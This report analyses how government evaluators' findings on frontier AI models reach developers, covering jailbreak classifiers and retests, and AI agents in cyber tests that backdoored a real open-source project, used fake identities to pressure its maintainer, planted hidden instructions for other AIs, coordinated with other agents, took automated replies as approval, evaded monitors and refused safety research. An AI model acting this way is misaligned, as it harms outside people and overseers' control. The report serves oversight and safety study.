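The original system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Anthropic found that this system remained vulnerable to two broad types of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless and has the model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. A classifier given only the disguised answer may be unable to detect the harmful content. Engineers could train it to recognise each disguise, but attackers would keep inventing new ones.

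Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it also required 50 per cent more computation. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a simpler first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the main classifier. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges, because a flag leads to a second check and not to a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations. The model does those calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

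The first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed. The new system adds about 1 per cent. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to jailbreak it over more than 1,700 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and the post does not credit CAISI or AISI with the attacks that prompted the new design. The two classes of attack it describes closely resemble weaknesses the institutes had reported, so their work may well have contributed. It is unclear whether this is the restructuring Anthropic announced in September 2025 or another one.

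A redesign of this kind takes months of research, so a developer close to a launch will often patch first. That is reasonable if someone remains responsible for fixing the underlying weakness. Otherwise, the developer may mark the report as resolved once the patch blocks the original attack, and the next evaluator may find a variation of the attack that still works.

### What stricter filters cost

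A stricter classifier threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. A better design can reduce both missed attacks and mistaken refusals. Anthropic's first classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries, while the redesigned system refused 0.05 per cent in one month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them will usually reach something innocuous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although by the company's own account the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models. The new classifier also flags more harmless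 requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Users notice when safeguards flag harmless requests. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" would send a user to a weaker model. That is one customer's impression, but false alarms matter for security as well as convenience, because people who defend computer networks for a living are among the most likely to trigger a cyber classifier by accident.

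Developers have found some ways to limit the disruption when safeguards block legitimate requests. Anthropic passes a blocked Fable 5 request to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. OpenAI offers a retry on a less capable model and lets vetted security researchers and biologists apply for looser restrictions. It needed such measures for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure counts everything blocked, presumably including some legitimate work.

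The trade-off also appears in the model's training. On a set of difficult biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided wrongly refusing harmless requests 98.9 per cent of the time, up from 91.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8 to 94.3 per cent. OpenAI relies on its monitors to catch what the model lets through, so the whole system may not have become less safe, but an evaluator who tested only the model's refusals would have recorded a decline in safety.

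### Fixed and unfixed findings in 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the version it then gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. AISI said the same, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which makes this one of the few cases where both sides have published the same account. At release, people outside OpenAI could not tell whether the jailbreak had been fixed.

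OpenAI was more confident about its other testers' findings, reporting that the launch version of GPT-5.5 blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks they had found in biology and cybersecurity. In the biological tests, experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals, but a separate classifier identified the important cases. A weakness can therefore remain in one layer of a system while another layer keeps users from exploiting it.

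AISI had more time with GPT-5.6 and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. It often needed only hours to develop one, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the findings of four private testing organisations, which it says it fully mitigated before launch. OpenAI had probably at least partly mitigated AISI's individual attacks, but the class of weakness behind them probably remained at launch.

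Other figures in the card are consistent with this. On a deliberately hard set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biological content but only 80.6 per cent of high-risk cyber content. OpenAI had worked on its biological safeguards for longer. Cyber misuse may also be harder to detect, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

The public evidence on Anthropic's models differs because the best-documented finding came from Amazon, after release. By the time Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, Anthropic had almost completely blocked Amazon's technique, and it said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, so the company relies more on controlling who can use Mythos 5 than on repairing its filters.

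OpenAI claims that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It credits new training methods, and cites its own tests and a programme of internal and external testing and repair as evidence. The claim is too general to show whether altered versions of AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 still work.

### What a retest can show

The most basic retest repeats the original attack on the repaired system. The less often the attack worked before, the more attempts the retest needs. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be only about one in a thousand, assuming the attempts were independent. For an attack that works 1 per cent of the time, even 300 failures in a row would occur about 5 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. OpenAI does not report whether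 CAISI repeated its attack after the one-day fix.

OpenAI has published one before-and-after result for GPT-5.6, from an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks while using the best jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without one, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further defences. This is good evidence that OpenAI stopped that attack, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and AISI was finding other universal jailbreaks against the same family of safeguards.

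Repeating an old attack can give a misleading impression of progress. NIST describes an early example from CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, in which an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor had. CAISI and AISI then developed attacks specifically for the new version in a red-teaming exercise, and the success rate rose sharply. The model is old, but the lesson still applies because real attackers also adapt. A thorough retest therefore includes time to look for new attacks as well as repeat old ones.

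The retest should also include harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass any test made up only of attacks. If the evaluator runs the same set of ordinary questions before and after the repair, the developer can see how many more of them are now blocked and is less likely to quietly loosen the filter later when customers complain.

A retest works only if the evaluator receives the right system. The GPT-5.5 retest failed because AISI received a misconfigured version. An evaluator can reduce this risk by first sending a few requests that the new safeguard is known to block. If they go through, something is wrong with the setup. A retest also depends on continued access, which a developer can withhold. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did so with a later Claude model.

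CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards for Fable 5. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but the summary comes from the company being tested, and it omits the number of attempts, the success rate and how long CAISI spent looking for variations.

A safeguard that passes a retest may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. UK AISI states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although some took far more work than others. Developers also cannot count on a more capable model to be safer, because AISI found almost no correlation between general ability and resistance to attack in data from a public competition. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into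 their defences.

### Why open-weight models cannot be repaired

Every repair described so far depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a classifier, the change applies to all its customers, including attackers. With an open-weight model, however, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model privately.

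The developer cannot recall or change downloaded copies. It can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the weakness will keep the old one. They can also switch off any separate classifier that came with the model, and AISI notes that basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or ban those who misuse them. A government evaluator that discovers a dangerous weakness after release can still warn the people who might be harmed, and companies that offer the model as an online service can add their own filters.

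Useful feedback therefore has to come before release, and the test has to be harsher. If users can remove the safeguards, the evaluator has to examine what the model could do without them, and whether somebody could train it further to do more. Developers may be able to reduce the danger by leaving certain dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI reports early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but is uncertain how precise and effective the method is. If the method fails, the developer would have to train the model again or decide not to publish it.

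Open-weight models also limit how long a fix to a closed model is useful. They were four to eight months behind the best closed models, according to outside estimates cited in AISI's report. A fix that stops criminals from using a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore protect against that ability for only some months before a comparable one is available to download. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It gives software companies time to correct the vulnerabilities that the newest models can find, and governments time to prepare for the rest.

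## Findings about what models do unasked

Engineers can sometimes fix flaws in a product quickly, as OpenAI did within one business day with those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. They can seldom fix a model's behaviour that fast. When a model attacks a computer that nobody asked it to attack, the cause is probably its training, and engineers cannot directly remove a single tendency from a trained model.

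OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as separate risks, and it decided that GPT-6 Astra needed protection against both. Banning accounts, which helps with malicious users, does not stop a model from taking unauthorised actions while working for an honest customer.

### Why behaviour is harder to repair

Bad behaviour can be so rare that an evaluator never sees it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had the model redo part of each of 54,218 past employee coding tasks in simulation. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor flagged 34 of them for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval. At that rate, an evaluator who ran 500 such tasks would see no serious case about 73 per cent of the time, while a company whose agents did a million would have more than 600 serious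 cases.

The rate also depends on the setting. A model may respect limits under one set of instructions and ignore them under another, so a developer cannot tell from one test how often customers will encounter the behaviour.

Retraining is the only remedy that deals with the cause, but it is slow and may change other behaviour. A developer can instead monitor the model and stop it when it oversteps, though this leaves the tendency in place. It can also narrow the model's permissions, for example by cutting off the internet, but this limits what the model can do for its user. Even a written policy on when to ask for approval can help. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, such a policy reduced the share of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. Astra's share fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, presumably because training had already dealt with most of what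 the policy covers.

### AISI's tests of Claude models

AISI has deliberately looked for such behaviour in Anthropic's models. It published results for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and an update on its methods in April 2026. In these tests, the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the evaluators check whether it sabotages AI safety research.

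AISI found no confirmed cases of sabotage. But according to an unsigned summary by Nexairi Mentis, the unreleased Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, partly because of concerns about its direction. Refusal is less worrying than sabotage because the user can see it, but it weakens the test, since a model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed either model in response. AISI later ran the same kind of test on GPT-6 Astra and found no sabotage and very few refusals, so the Astra result is somewhat more informative.

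### The incident of July 2026

The most serious behaviour that AISI has reported turned up by accident in a test of hacking ability. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for such tests, with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it usually does in such tests.

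On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. One agent had spent 34 hours on its attack, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

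AISI reviewed every run and counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, across 10 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

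Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in about 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3 per cent of Sol's 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the models because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI has not established that it tested Mythos 5 and Sol under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, since some agents used what others had left, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

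AISI gives several causes. The agents persisted with a hard task, and faulty prompts in some runs led them to believe it had no legitimate solution. Yet agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. A developer who receives such a finding has to work out how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the test.

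### What the developers changed

AISI told GitHub about the attack before publishing its account on 4 August, and contacted other people affected. AISI does not say in the account when or how it told Anthropic and OpenAI, only that it was still investigating with both. Eastern Eye reports that AISI also notified the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

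OpenAI made a public statement the same day about a different case. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment run by Irregular, a private testing company. OpenAI had a bigger problem in July, when agents in one of its internal evaluations broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. AISI's finding of two actions in one Sol run probably had little influence on these changes.

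Anthropic's most detailed response concerns four other incidents, in which Claude models accessed real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic planned to assess AISI's transcripts separately (Anthropic, 2026). But one of the four incidents involved Mythos 5 and was fairly similar to what AISI found, so the response shows what a developer can do with this sort of finding.

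During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later restarted the model from chosen points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The company now thinks it was a mistake to take the model's stated belief mostly at face value in July.

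Anthropic had less success finding a cause in training. It found examples of the same biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the training probably did not reward it directly. Adding more alignment exercises reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That reduction is large by Anthropic's own measure, but far less complete than its fix for the jailbreak Amazon reported, where a new classifier blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts.

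Monitoring mostly did better. Anthropic found in testing that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught these behaviours. Another set of monitors, which check the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted that reasoning as evidence that the environment was simulated. A developer who relies on such monitors could therefore miss cases in which a model's own reasoning has led it to a mistaken conclusion.

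Anthropic also added new tests to its pre-release checks, including a hacking exercise whose only solution is out of bounds. None of its earlier exercises had both lacked a permitted solution and given mixed signs of whether the scenario was real.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also built a test from recent incidents and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before release. Astra faced simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models generated the simulated internet's responses, so Astra could not reach anything real. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

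OpenAI published the early results in Astra's system card on 3 September. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI published its own account on 28 September, with higher figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It is unclear why AISI's later figure is higher than the card's. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so it may have changed the scenario or how it counted attacks.

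Clearer instructions therefore helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. In the later tests, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI restricted it to a list of local systems. The limits of the task often appeared in its reasoning before it went beyond them.

Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This may be the most useful detail for developers, who could train agents to treat anything short of clear human approval as a refusal, or have the software enforce that rule.

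OpenAI presented Astra as better aligned than Sol, and had evidence for it. After the Hugging Face incident, the company planted forbidden but tempting targets in some of its hardest hacking tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra in none. In AISI's test, however, Astra behaved much worse than Sol.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI's forbidden targets were part of the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's were outside projects on a simulated internet, and a model may learn to leave one kind of target alone but not the other. Greater skill may also explain part of AISI's result, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it begins. It probably does not explain all of it, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often generally. The disagreement is a good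 reason to have an outside evaluator, because OpenAI had built its test around its own incident and AISI tried a different situation.

OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to explain more fully that finding no failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere. It had also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. This is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. It is unclear whether OpenAI made any change specifically because of AISI's result.

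### AISI's pause and new controls

The July incident also changed how AISI tests models. On the day of the alert, AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. According to Eastern Eye, AISI then halted some testing programmes and suspended further tests of Mythos. On 1 October 2026, about nine weeks after the alert, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work still to be done.

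In its August report, AISI promised controls on where an agent can go on the internet and said that staff would have to justify any internet access. It was also introducing real-time test monitoring that can block an agent's actions. In July, only general security monitoring had caught the agent, and by then it had approached real people. AISI also planned to check that each task has a legitimate solution, search past evaluations for similar behaviour, and have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident.

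The pause left developers without some of AISI's tests. Other work continued, such as the simulated attacks on imaginary projects, which could not reach anyone outside. But developers who wanted an independent measurement of hacking ability under realistic conditions had fewer options. Private testing had run into similar problems. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had paused the evaluations in which its models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies. It is unclear how long the suspended tests were unavailable, how many results arrived late, or whether any developer delayed a launch to wait for one.

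AISI ran its hardest cyber test yet in late 2026 with the internet off, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Another setup error gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI intended, but this time it could affect only the score. Criminals do have the internet, so a model that cannot look things up or download tools during a test may appear less capable than it is.

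### Do artificial tests exaggerate the behaviour?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a blog about AI, found the July attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the classifiers. His objection is reasonable, since ordinary customers do not get Mythos 5 or Sol in that form, and few of them assign a hacking task that seems impossible. AISI went further with Astra by building a situation that resembled earlier incidents, so it was testing the model where it already expected problems.

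AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour in July, and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. But it had not told any agent to deceive people. It also argues that harm may come from agents working inside an AI company with privileged access, where conditions can be closer to its test than to a public chatbot. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents support that argument, since they too happened in evaluations with safeguards off.

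Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably because a genie grants a wish literally and ignores what the person would have wanted. If he is right, it could happen on any hard task with unstated limits, not only in the hacking tests where people noticed it.

A more difficult problem is that a model may recognise a simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, AISI's results are weak evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI acknowledges this in Astra's system card, but responds that models in earlier incidents had also claimed that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and had then attacked real targets. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support that response. Anthropic's newer models are harder to judge, because in the simulated version of the incident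 they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Apollo Research, which tested Astra over three days, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because of these mentions and partly because it had so little time.

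Records of past runs provide another check, since most of the runs were not designed to provoke this behaviour. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. This suggests such incidents are very rare, but the search's first stage found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, so in most runs the model probably could not have reached a real target.

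## How findings enter a company's decision to release

AISI and CAISI deal mostly with engineers, who can fix a safeguard but do not decide when to release a model. A finding affects that decision only if it reaches the people who make it. Developers describe in their safety frameworks how evidence should reach these people, and the wording determines whether a company must seek outside findings or is only allowed to.

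### The rules at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. They record the results in a Capabilities Report. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" capability if it could create a new kind of danger. For a model at either level, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains.

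Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides and may accept the remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

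Government evaluators have no fixed place in this process, and OpenAI decides in each case whether to seek an outside opinion. If it judges that a model's abilities need deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". It attaches similar conditions to outside tests of safeguards, and the advisory group "may opt" to ask independent experts about the evidence.

OpenAI commits somewhat more firmly to considering findings it did not request. It promises that if it sees reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. A jailbreak report from AISI would presumably count as such evidence. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI can reopen an existing safety assessment when new data surfaces. But OpenAI promises only a review, and it decides the outcome itself.

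In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. Under this framework, the company writes down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. The advisory group and external experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". The 2025 framework is about disasters that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a finding could matter under it but fall below the older one's threshold.

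The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. An evaluator who sees a model early enough could influence either review. But OpenAI says only that its advisory group "may" review these decisions, and it is unclear what role government evaluators have in them.

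### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic last substantially revised its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company says on its transparency page that every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with its conclusions about whether to continue developing and deploying its models. The reports go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. They are also "subject to review by independent external parties", a stronger commitment to outside scrutiny than OpenAI made in 2025.

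The external reviewers examine Anthropic's reasoning about risk on a schedule that need not match its model launches. It is less certain that AISI, CAISI or METR will test any individual model. Anthropic lists such testing among techniques that it "may employ", which is consistent with the fact that it withheld a later Claude model from AISI before release.

Evidence about Google DeepMind is thinner and mostly comparative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final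 say. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. Three other companies, not including Google DeepMind or OpenAI, mentioned a similar role.

These scores measure companies' written commitments before the 2026 revisions, so actual practice could be better or worse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is slightly more encouraging because it lists internal and external oversight among the elements that companies' policies share, though METR describes these as intentions. According to The New York Times, AISI has found major gaps in Google's Gemini as well as in Claude, but Google does not seem to have published an account of how it responded, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

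The loose wording also makes these commitments harder to enforce by law. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised outside tests only when feasible, a regulator would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

### What a finding can change

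Most often, a finding leads to a fix before launch. The best-documented case is OpenAI's work with AISI on biological safeguards before GPT-5, although the details come from OpenAI. OpenAI also worked on fixing the cyber jailbreaks AISI had found before it released GPT-5.6, but AISI expected to find more.

A finding could also change the risk level that a company assigns to a model, although no public case shows a government evaluator's result doing this. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, so an evaluator would not have to prove that a model was dangerous to get its level raised. One strong result that OpenAI could not explain away might be enough. It should be much harder for an evaluator to get the level lowered, because OpenAI regards any single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

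The closest thing to a documented case comes from OpenAI's account of its external testing. OpenAI reports that external assessors reviewed its methods and evidence and pointed out "decision-relevant gaps", which it addressed while preparing its recommendation. Outside criticism therefore sometimes arrives before the decision, but it may improve the evidence for a recommendation without changing the recommendation.

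The third possible effect is a narrower or later release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and OpenAI restricted parts of GPT-6 Astra, but there is no good evidence that a government evaluator's finding caused either decision. The delay of GPT-5.6 is a separate case because the US government was involved. No company is known to have cancelled a release because of an evaluator's finding. The closest candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in autumn 2026.

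### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The company gave the model to selected partners for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times.

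The published findings cannot have caused a restriction that Anthropic had already announced. AISI could still have influenced the restriction privately, since it normally shares results with companies and may have had some results while Anthropic was deciding. Settling this would require knowing when AISI received the model and when it first reported back.

Anthropic would probably have restricted Mythos Preview even without AISI's help. It gave the model's hacking ability as its reason, and had presumably measured that ability itself before saying so publicly. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the known sequence of events.

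AISI's contribution is easier to see after the announcement. When a company claims that its new product is too dangerous to sell, outsiders may reasonably suspect that the claim is partly advertising. AISI gave them a second opinion from outside Anthropic, and security experts cited it widely. AISI's assessment may also have helped Anthropic decide how many more organisations should get the model, though there is no direct evidence of that.

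### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned in early August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. It planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). So OpenAI's concern and some of its stricter security came before those evaluations. OpenAI said it was committed to working with governments and safety institutes, but it did not say what it would do if they disagreed with it.

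On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, citing automated tests and expert assessments. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well again, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

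OpenAI does not name a government evaluator in its explanation of the rating. AISI or CAISI may have supplied some of the evidence that OpenAI gathered in August, but the tests OpenAI describes seem enough to justify the rating on their own.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names two other causes of the slower development schedule: the attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, and the early evidence about Astra's abilities. When the model came out on 3 September, OpenAI offered its advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, and planned to follow with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Axios reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to secure their systems.

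AISI also tested whether Astra would attack outside targets unasked. OpenAI printed the early results in the system card, so it had them before launch, and it released the model anyway. The monitoring for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI added to Astra's tool use is more relevant to this test than the limits on cyber features, which are aimed mainly at malicious customers. OpenAI says the monitoring takes significant computing power. It had planned some monitoring of this kind before the launch and gives general reasons for it, so AISI's result may have strengthened the case for it or may have made no difference.

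A finding can also lose prominence as staff summarise the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about Astra's safety. One is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, a claim based on OpenAI's own tests. The list leaves out AISI's result, which appears in the much longer system card. What OpenAI's leaders read before they approved the launch is not publicly known, but an executive who read only a summary like this one would not have learned of the result.

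### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence so far that bad test results can stop a launch at the company. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back, and gave this as an example of what it does "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". That wording suggests a postponement, but AISI has since tested a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have decided to replace 6.1 instead of releasing it.

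The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve the model. AISI could have contributed indirectly. Its test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI knew about by 3 September, concerned the same kind of misbehaviour, and a company that has just learned that one model attacks outside targets will probably look harder for the problem in the next. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to look after the Hugging Face attack in July. AISI published its full account of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, the same day the Wall Street Journal reported the shelving, so the publication is unlikely to have influenced the decision.

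### How safety staff can use a finding

A company's safety staff may find a weakness themselves but fail to persuade colleagues to delay a launch. Colleagues can call them overcautious, or point out that they designed the test to find a problem. An AISI report on the same weakness is harder to dismiss, because its testers have no stake in the dispute and have often attacked competitors' models too. Staff also know that the evaluator might publish its findings, and that the company will have to decide what to say about them in the system card.

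OpenAI can include a government evaluator's report in its Safeguards Report, which is supposed to cover how well each safeguard works and any notable limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for more tests or recommend different conditions for release. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. An employee who thinks the company has ignored its own rules can file a formal complaint.

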